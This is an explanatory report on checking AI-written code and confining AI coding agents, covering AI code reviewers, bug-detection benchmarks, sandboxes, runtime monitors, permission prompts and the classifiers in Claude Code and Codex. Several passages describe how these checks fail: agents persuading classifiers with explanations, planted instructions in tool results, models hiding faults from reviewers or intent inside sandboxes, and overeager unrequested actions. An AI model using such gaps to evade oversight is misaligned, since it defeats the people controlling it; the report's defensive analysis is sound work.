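If people can't read all the code, another model might be able to review it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its coding models to review code as well as write it.

Earlier AI reviewers mostly saw only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but a reviewer who sees only a call to `delete_old_files` can't tell whether the function follows links. OpenAI gave its reviewer the whole repository (all of a project's files and their history) and let it run code, so it could look up the function or test it on a folder containing a link. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review helped further.

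OpenAI then had to decide how readily the reviewer should speak up. A reviewer that mentions every suspicion will miss less, but its users will spend their days checking false alarms, and may switch it off. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss somewhat more in exchange for comments that people would trust. They express the value of a comment like this:

```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
        − cost of checking the comment
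        − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose, for example, that a bug would cause ten hours of work if missed, that checking a comment takes half an hour, and that the trust lost through a false alarm is as bad as losing another half-hour. If the reviewer is 20% sure of the bug, commenting is worth 2 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 hours, so it should comment. At 5%, the value is about minus half an hour, so it should not. If the bug could instead empty a shared drive and cause 1,000 hours of work, a comment is worth about nine hours even when the reviewer is only 1% sure. Using the same confidence threshold for all comments would therefore be a mistake, and teams whose code deletes things should want a reviewer that comments even when it is less sure. OpenAI lets teams adjust the threshold through written instructions.

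By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request within the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's agent Codex had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests. These are decent figures for the usefulness of comments, but they don't measure what share of the faults the reviewer commented on.

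Trębacz and colleagues tested the new reviewer on problems that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones even when limited to a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But this result is weak evidence about faults that nobody had found before. The earlier reviewer might have missed a whole class of faults, and the new one could miss the same class without lowering its score.

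The result does support the main argument for AI review, that it can grow along with the amount of code. Showing that a change is wrong takes one good counterexample, while writing a correct change may take a long search through possible designs. A company can also run as many copies of a reviewer as it can pay for, and the price is low. The best reviewer Yang and colleagues tested cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes per pull request. The average developer at the company He and colleagues studied had 44 pull requests a month, which would cost about $130 to review. The company was already spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code.

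Osmani adds that an AI reviewer does not tire by the thirtieth pull request of the day, and reports that Anthropic's reviewer raised the share of the company's pull requests that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Even a mediocre AI reviewer can be an improvement if the pull request would otherwise be approved without comment.

### Tests with known faults

Measuring how many faults a reviewer misses requires code with known faults. Yang and colleagues collected bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of them before the code was merged, while the other half had escaped review and were discovered later. For each of 1,000 bugs, the researchers restored the project to its earlier state and asked an AI agent to review the pull request that had introduced the bug, without telling it that there was one. Three other models then judged whether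 the bug was among the agent's top five findings.

The best reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that had escaped. I find the second figure more impressive because those bugs got past whatever human review the projects had. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7% of all the bugs.

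People score 50% in this comparison because the researchers built the set so that half of the bugs were ones people had caught, so the score doesn't measure their skill. The combined score for people and Opus 5, 82.1%, also depends on that choice, since it consists of the half people caught plus the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 caught. It does show that the two groups miss different things. In the researchers' statistical comparison, people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, and AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs.

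The AI reviewers did worse on long pull requests, on those that mixed several kinds of change, and when the bug wasn't visible in the changed lines. The last of these helps explain why performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The agents could run code but mostly read it, and Opus 5 ran something in about one step in ten. Some agents also believed a misleading description or comment in the code they were reviewing.

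Detection rates were much lower in another test, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which uses 584 pull requests that introduced known defects. Even the strongest systems it covers found only about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. The two tests use different bugs and different reviewers, so I would not average their results. A claim that AI reviewers find 70% of faults, or 30%, is incomplete unless it specifies which reviewer and which faults.

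Neither number measures how often a reviewer objects to good code. Opus 5 made about six findings per pull request in the test by Yang and colleagues, who checked only whether the known bug was among them. The other findings might have been real bugs or false alarms that would waste a developer's time.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of error on faults that are especially hard to find. They took 90 changes that agents had written to fix problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests for those problems, so an automatic check would have accepted them, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and the researchers' own corrections. Three of Anthropic's models reviewed each change at three settings for effort, which controls how much work the model does before it answers.

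| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, out of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct changes rejected, out of 35 (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Even the best combination accepted 45% of the wrong changes. At low effort, the model sometimes skipped its private reasoning, and every such review ended in approval, including six in which Opus approved wrong changes. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, as the researchers estimate for Django changes that pass the original tests, about one in eleven accepted changes would still be wrong after review by Opus at high effort. That is a real improvement for 12 cents per review, but it isn't reliable enough to serve as a gate.

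The true miss rate may be lower. The stronger tests came from the official fixes, and some check behaviour that the original problem report never asked for. When another instance of Opus compared the tests with the reports, it judged that 32 of the 55 "wrong" changes failed on something the report did not require, and that only six clearly failed on something it did. All three models did best on those six. So part of this apparent failure to find faults is really a disagreement about what counts as a fault, which is the same difficulty that people face when they write a specification. (Shen's company, Trust My Bot, develops an agent harness that has an AI review each change, though these results are hardly an advertisement for it.)

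### Shared blind spots

The most serious objection to having AI check AI is that the author and the reviewer may make the same mistakes. Osmani describes a loop in which the agents that write, review and judge the code have "broadly correlated blind spots". If the author overlooks that Windows has junctions as well as symbolic links, a reviewer built on the same model may overlook it too. A machine-checked proof avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

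OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, the agent whose code it reviews. In tests on known problems, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer consistently caught a larger share of the problems in people's code than in Codex's. When it had less computation, its performance also fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if Codex makes fewer obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to find.

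Separate contexts, like those Sumner gave the reviewers, address part of the problem. A reviewer that doesn't inherit the author's reasoning is less likely to repeat its mistakes, but it still has the same gaps in its knowledge. Shen and colleagues ran Opus a second time on 20 of their 90 changes and got the same verdict every time. Asking the same model again therefore seems to add little, although with only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. Smaller models from the same company may not help much either. A software error had left three changes out of the main experiment, and when the researchers ran the reviews later, all three models accepted all three changes at every level of effort, although two of the changes were wrong.

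Relying on memory may be another shared weakness. The official fixes for Django are public, and Opus could often reproduce them from the problem report alone. In reviews where it seemed to rely on memory of the official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. This doesn't prove that memory caused the difference, because those reviews may have involved harder changes.

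*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI reviewers checked five Python functions with planted bugs. Each function broke a convention of some trade. One divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days where the insurer should have used the actual number. The reviewers found anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on how obscure the convention was. A function for estimating interest rates between two dates used the wrong formula, and in all five runs the reviewer complained about something else and declared the code correct. With four models from three families, detection again ranged from 0% to 100%, and this time it also varied by family. Five functions are far too few to estimate a general miss rate, but they illustrate a kind of bug that more careful reading cannot reveal, because the convention isn't in the code and somebody who knows the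 trade has to supply it.

Osmani reports a trial in which an engineer ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places that at least one tool flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. Osmani concludes that teams should run two reviewers that differ as much as possible. That is sensible advice, but so little overlap also means that each tool finds a small part of the real faults, or that many of the flags aren't faults. If two tools each found 70% of the real faults independently of each other, they would have about half of all the real faults in common. The 617 places also exclude any fault that all four tools missed.

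Yang and colleagues tested combinations of reviewers on known bugs, which avoids that problem. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Telling a single agent to explore more thoroughly improved it by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. A more thorough first reading by a model therefore appears to be worth more than a second reading, at least for bugs introduced by accident.

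Shen and colleagues cite a study of deliberate bugs, in which an AI judge looked for security patches designed to deceive it. Its average accuracy was 55.4%, while random guessing would get 50% if half of the patches were bad. A model could also write deceptive code itself. Trębacz and colleagues write that they watch for signs that a model is learning to get around its own reviewer, but that they have no clean way to measure this. They compare how often the reviewer makes useful comments on Codex's code and on people's, but a model would receive fewer useful comments whether it became better at hiding faults or better at writing code.

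## How can running code be paused, blocked or confined?

Code that passes review can still do harm when it runs on real files, and the last chance to prevent that harm is while the code is running. The strictest runtime controls limit what code can reach, whether or not anyone judges it safe. Others have a person or a model judge each action, and the weakest relies on a user watching the screen and pressing a key in time. How much harm each control can prevent depends largely on the information available when the decision is made.

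### Sandboxes

A program has to go through the operating system to delete a file, and the operating system can block the request. A sandbox gives the operating system a list of the folders and network addresses the program may use. Anthropic built Claude Code's sandbox on Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and on bubblewrap, a Linux tool. By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the computer's files but can write only to its working folder and subfolders. Every program the command starts inherits these limits, so they apply whether the agent tries to delete a file with a shell command or with a Python script it has just written.

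Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved hosts. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network, because otherwise an agent under an attacker's influence could read the user's login keys and send them to a stranger.

The sandbox allows or blocks an action based only on the path or host name, not the action's purpose. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can still delete the entire working folder, because it needs permission to write there. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a harmless upload to an approved host from a harmful one.

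Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own tools for reading and editing files, which follow permission rules instead. Anthropic suggests running the whole program in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, to put everything inside one boundary. If the built-in sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, so a company that depends on the sandbox should change that setting.

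Codex starts with network access off and a sandbox that usually confines it to the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For its own staff, OpenAI requires the sandbox, as well as approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain. The drawback is that someone has to update the list of allowed folders and websites whenever the agent needs a new one.

### Restricted interpreters

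Unlike a sandbox, which confines code without examining it, a restricted interpreter runs the code itself, one statement at a time, and refuses anything outside a permitted part of the language. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at the bank Capital One. The interpreter turns a Python program into a tree of its grammatical parts, as a static analyser does, and rejects the program if the tree contains a forbidden construct. Otherwise, it carries out each step in the tree, keeping track of the variables. Whoever sets it up lists the permitted functions, packages and tools, and can limit running time and the depth of nested loops.

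Controlling code while it runs avoids some of the difficulties of static analysis. A time limit stops every infinite loop, and STELP can block code from running downloaded text simply because `exec` isn't on its list of allowed functions.

Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 634 short programs. It blocked all 470 that contained a planted fault and ran 98.1% of the 164 safe ones. The test favoured STELP because they wrote its list of permissions to cover what the safe programs needed and little else. An agent doing office work needs permission to open files and call outside services, and each of these permissions increases the harm its code could do.

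At each step, STELP has access to the current values of the program's variables, which a person reading the code beforehand does not. It has no information about what happens inside a permitted tool. It can also stop a program halfway, as in one example where a program searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP carries out the first two steps and blocks the third, but the addition stays in the database.

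### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules concern the order of actions. An agent may have good reason to read a password and to send a message, but a cautious user might not want it to send anything after reading the password. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules of this kind can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one.

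Schneider describes such a rule as an automaton, which is a set of states with a list of the moves between them. The rule "send nothing after reading a secret" needs two states:

| Current state | Next action | Decision | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read | Anything except reading a secret | Allow | No secret read |
| No secret read | Read a secret | Allow | Secret read |
| Secret read | Anything except sending | Allow | Secret read |
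| Secret read | Send | Halt | None |

Suppose an agent sends a progress report, reads a password file, edits a settings file and tries to send a second report. The monitor allows the first three actions and halts the agent at the fourth, even if the second report has nothing to do with the password. Whether the password influenced the report depends on what the agent would have written if the password had been different, and the monitor has data from only one run. It therefore has to enforce a stricter rule than the user wants.

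Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens. The exact definition is:

```
If a run breaks the rule, then there is some step
after which no continuation of the run can repair it.
```

A monitor can enforce the rule "send nothing after reading a secret" because sending the message breaks the rule, and no later action can undo that. It can't enforce "every customer who pays eventually receives the service", because a run that has taken payment but not yet provided the service could still satisfy the rule. If the monitor allows the payment, the program may stop before providing the service, but forbidding the payment would also prevent every honest sale. The monitor can block the program's other actions until the customer has received the service, but it can't make the program provide it.

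Monitors can't enforce even every safety property. For example, a monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a file, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant action and that the program can't alter the monitor. The first assumption takes work to satisfy, because whoever writes a rule about sending has to identify every operation that counts as "sending".

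Researchers now apply rules of this kind to agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that checks each proposed action against rules about order, for instance that the agent must verify a customer's identity before it opens the account. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote a general rule for irreversible actions:

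```
always, for every a:
    if destructive(a), then approved(a) at some earlier time
```

They ran this and four similar rules over recordings of agents from existing security tests. In one large collection, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Those recordings contained no approvals, so every risky action looked unapproved, and a plain list of risky commands would have worked as well. To check such a rule reliably, a monitor needs a reliable record of approvals.

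Rules about what must eventually happen have a practical substitute. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks the agent's request to finish until the agent has completed the required steps. This replaces "the agent eventually makes a backup" with "the agent never finishes without a backup", which is a safety property. The agent may still crash or run out of money before it makes the backup.

Monitors can enforce more policies if they aren't limited to halting a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that hold actions back and release them later. If every set of changes must end with an entry in an audit log, for example, the monitor can let the program continue as if its changes had gone through, but carry them out only when the program writes the entry. *Cordon* (2026) does something similar for agents, grouping the steps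 of a task and holding back outside effects until the whole group passes a check.

Holding back an action works only when the program can continue without a real response from the outside world. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, examine what the program does with it, and then decide not to send the email.

### Permission prompts

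A monitor can enforce only the rules someone has written down, and nobody writes down everything they care about. A permission prompt lets a person decide, and that person may know something the rules don't cover, such as that a folder contains the only copy of last year's accounts. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network.

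The user has the proposed command and the conversation so far. That is often enough to judge a command such as "delete report.txt", but not one that starts a script the user hasn't read.

Users can reduce prompts by writing rules that allow, block or always ask about certain commands. Anthropic applies block rules in every mode, including the one that skips all prompts. Allow rules are riskier when they are broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since an agent can write any program in Python, such a rule approves almost anything.

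A prompt also needs somebody to answer it. When Claude Code recognises a command that would delete the user's home folder or the root of the file system, it asks the user for permission, even in auto mode. If nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent continues with something else. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further commands of this kind immediately. Refusing by default is sensible because losing some of the agent's work is less harmful than losing the home folder.

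### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's permission classifier runs in auto mode, now the default for terminal sessions on every plan. Each action goes through a series of checks in a fixed order.

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, but suspends the broadest ones, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most powerful commands skip the classifier. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project, except for a few files such as the version history and Claude Code's settings. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect the allowed edits later through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

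The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. On Anthropic's own traffic, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones. The second stage seldom runs, because most actions pass the first.

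The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its actions.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations because a capable agent could use them to steer it to a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It doesn't receive the results because they may contain planted instructions. If the agent reads a file containing instructions to send the user's passwords to a website, the classifier receives only the user's request and the attempt to send passwords to an unknown address, which nothing in the request calls for.

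Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other combinations of input. Adding explanations and results made it worse at recognising overeager actions. With only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages are therefore worth including, even though people often phrase requests vaguely.

With this design, the classifier can't check where the agent got a fact. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. Claude Code fills one such gap itself by checking for unsaved changes to a project before running a command that might discard them, and passing the result to the classifier.

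A user can forbid an action in conversation. If the user says "don't push" (don't upload the changes), the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides it is time to push. The ban can disappear from a long session, as any instruction can, so Anthropic recommends a block rule for any ban that must stay in force. Permission has to be more specific than a ban. "You can force-push" does not allow the agent to overwrite a shared project's history, because it doesn't name the branch.

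When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt instead of ending the session. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent is misguided or that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

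This fallback works only if a user is present. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run that reached either limit. According to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The agent can then finish the rest of the task, but one that keeps proposing dangerous actions is no longer stopped at the limit.

When an agent delegates work to another agent, the subordinate receives its task as though it came from the user, so everything in the task appears to have the user's approval. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subordinate starts, while it can still compare the task with the real user's words. It also reviews the work at the end, but if it finds a problem then, it only attaches a warning to the report.

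### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent relies mainly on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex runs freely inside its sandbox and has to ask before doing anything beyond it. A second Codex agent, the reviewer, answers these requests in the user's place.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex performed 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer 720 questions instead of three.

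They give a good reason for having a separate reviewer. The agent's training rewards it for completing tasks, so it may come to treat a boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether an action should cross the boundary.

OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic gives its classifier. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions with their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but seldom does. For job abc123, it could check the number against the list. The extra information also exposes it to the persuasive explanations and planted instructions that Anthropic keeps from its classifier.

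However, the reviewer checks fewer actions. It does not check a script that deletes every file in the project if the sandbox allows the agent to write there. In Claude Code, running such a script without a sandbox would normally require the classifier's approval. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model might act entirely inside the sandbox.

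The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer still checks. Both companies present these systems as a way to reduce risk, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised users to keep running the agent in an isolated environment.

### What a stop leaves behind

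A user who is watching can interrupt the agent, and may notice things the classifier would miss, because the results and the agent's explanations appear on the screen. But the results appear after the action has begun, and a script that prints nothing gives no warning. Some failures also happen too quickly for anyone to react.

An interruption, unlike a permission prompt, can come in the middle of an action, and its effects depend on what the program was doing. Suppose a program is moving money between two accounts in a database, using a transaction, which guarantees that either both balances change or neither does. If somebody kills the program after the first change, the database detects the broken connection and undoes the change. If somebody only freezes the program, the connection stays open, and other programs that need those accounts may have to wait.

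No such guarantee covers work spread over several independent services. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies the customer. If the first service doesn't answer in time, the agent can't tell whether the invoice exists. The service may never have received the request, or it may have created the invoice and failed to report back. Repeating the whole task could bill the customer twice, while stopping could leave a legitimate bill unsent.

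If the agent looks for the invoice and doesn't find it, a retry could still create a duplicate, because the original request may be on its way. Stopping the agent does not recall that request. Some services accept an identifying key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key, so retrying with that key is safe until it expires. With other services, the agent may have to wait until the first request can no longer take effect, or hand the problem to a person.

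Zhu and colleagues simulated 37 such situations. A planner that weighed every possible next step completed the task safely in 28 of them, as did three simpler methods. They then gave two language models the same evidence with and without the planner's recommendations. The models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks with the recommendations and nine without. The planner had a full list of the ways each simulated service might behave, which an agent using real services wouldn't have. Some tasks had no safe way to finish even with that list.

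### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved state that a user can return to. Anthropic's Claude Code saves one before each user message and keeps copies of the affected files for the latest 100 checkpoints. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

Anthropic notes that rewinding files through its developer tools does not rewind the conversation. When work resumes, the agent's prompt still describes changes that no longer exist, and the agent may build on them. If the user rewinds only the conversation, the changes remain in the files, but the agent has no record of making them.

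These checkpoints cover only changes made with Claude's own editing tools. If the agent deletes a file with a shell command or a script, Claude Code usually has no copy to restore. A backup of the whole disk would cover more, but it takes time and storage space, and it can't unsend an email.

For effects outside the computer, the usual remedy is a compensating action, a new action that makes up for an earlier one. If an agent books a room, charges a card and then fails to arrange catering, it can refund the card and cancel the room. Undoing the latest step first is usually right, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that every permission to change something outside the computer should come with instructions for undoing the change.

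A compensating action, such as cancelling a hotel booking, seldom leaves things as if nothing had happened. The hotel may keep a fee, and guests who received an invitation will need a second message. Another agent may already have used the booking. The refund request can also time out, leaving the agent unsure whether it went through. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that an earlier system relied on a language model to identify the right compensating action, which the model may get wrong.

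Few agent systems have a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and retain memory, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Stopping the deletion function

Suppose the agent has put its function for deleting old files into a script and proposes to run "python3 cleanup.py". The folder still contains the link to the office's shared drive.

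In a sandbox that allows changes only to that folder, the operating system checks where the link leads and blocks the deletion of anything on the shared drive. The sandbox doesn't protect the old tax records in the folder itself. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also doesn't run directly on Windows, where junctions occur, so Anthropic tells Windows users to run the agent in a Linux environment, a container or a virtual machine.

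A permission prompt would show the user only the command. The classifier would do better, because it takes into account the text of scripts the agent has written. It would probably block this script, because by default it blocks irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and a request to "free some space" doesn't name any such files. However, it has no listing of the folder and so no evidence of the link.

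If the user interrupts the script after it starts, some files will already be gone. The original function prints nothing, so nobody will have a list of them, and Claude Code's checkpoints won't contain them. Running the script again would continue the deletion.

A safer function would set each old file aside and record the move:

```python
def set_aside(item, holding, log):
    target = holding / str(uuid4())      # a new, unique name
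    log.write(f"{item}\t{target}\n")
    log.flush()                          # write the line now
    item.rename(target)
```

The compensating action is to read the log from the end and move each file back. The function logs each move before making it, so an interruption between the two steps leaves an entry for a move that never happened. Whoever restores the files therefore has to check where each one is. Logging after the move would be worse, because an interruption could leave a moved file with a meaningless name and no record of where it came from.

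Setting files aside on the same disk doesn't free any space. Somebody still has to delete them permanently, but the user can first look through the log and restore the tax records.

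## Do people and classifiers stop the right actions?

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the user refuses the dangerous action, and a classifier prevents it only if it blocks the action. Neither is much use if it also stops most harmless actions. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published an experiment that compared people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands.

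### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

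Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

With this many sessions, chance could shift either overall percentage by only about two points. But the testers weren't protecting their own work, and people are less careful when they have little to lose. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission prompts, and 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Owners of real files might therefore refuse more often than the testers did, but they would have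 to refuse more than six times as often to match the classifier. The testers also had a reason to be careful, because they knew they were being evaluated.

The classifier's 89% also needs some caution. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only ten, the experiment would be good evidence about people but much weaker evidence about the classifier, which would have judged the same ten commands repeatedly. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for people or the classifier in the experiment, and a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. "Clearly dangerous" commands are also the easiest to judge, because they are dangerous whatever the user wanted.

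The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar prompts stop reading them. But testers who never read the prompts would reach the fiftieth one sooner, so unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, the late group may have contained more careless people from the start.

Finally, Anthropic was measuring its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. That doesn't justify dismissing a gap of 75 percentage points, but someone else should repeat the test.

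People did much better in the nearest independent comparison. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond its task. Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

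They had only 18 prompts to read, and each described an everyday action in plain language. For a second group, a model screened the actions first and sent the doubtful ones to the participant. The model sent on all seven, and participants approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals may have been sincere. For example, most people in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

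A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which put off most decisions until the prompt appeared, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

### What a 97% approval rate means

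Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that allows some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

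These settings are good evidence that people find the prompts a burden, but the approval rate is much weaker evidence that people don't read them. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous command, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would still approve 99.9% of prompts, which is more than real users approve.

The arithmetic shows why. Let p be the share of prompts that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous commands the user refuses, and f the share of harmless ones the user refuses:

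```
approval rate = (1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × (1 − d)
```

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, raising the share of dangerous commands that users refuse from 13.6% to 100% lowers the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on how often users refuse harmless commands, which they may do because they would rather do the job another way. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires showing them some, as Anthropic's vendor did.

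In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the questions about prompts. Of these, 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. (They could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

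However, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they look harder at anything unexpected. That would be a sensible way to save effort, since people could skim harmless commands and still stop at dangerous ones. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly did not stop at the dangerous command. People may overestimate how careful they are, or the testers may have cared less than they would have at work. We can't tell which from the two studies.

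If reviewer fatigue is real, asking more questions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of a reviewer who tires. Anthropic's rates can illustrate the effect. Suppose a long session contains ten dangerous actions. If the harness asks about 20 actions, eight of them dangerous, the reviewer would refuse an average of 1.4 dangerous actions at the early rate of 17%. If it asks about 300 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, the reviewer would refuse closer to 0.5, because most of the questions would come after the rate had fallen to 5%. This example is only a calculation, as are the results in the paper, which did not test people.

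### The classifier's errors

The experiment used planted commands, but Anthropic's engineering post of March 2026 had already reported how the classifier handled actions that agents actually proposed. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions.

The classifier missed about nine of the 52 dangerous actions, or 17%, so a few more or fewer misses would have changed the figure a good deal. The standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate.

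The interval accounts only for chance, and the result is uncertain for other reasons too. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic tuned the classifier's first stage on the same cases, so the classifier might do worse on new ones. The test also predates the classifier's current model.

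In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user says "clean up the PR", and the agent proposes a forced upload that would overwrite the project's history. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user didn't mention overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

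A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, which is an assumed rate, then 100,000 actions would lead to these blocks:

```
dangerous:     100 × 83%   =  83 blocked
harmless:   99,900 × 0.4%  = 400 blocked

share of blocks that are justified: 83 / 483 = 17%
```

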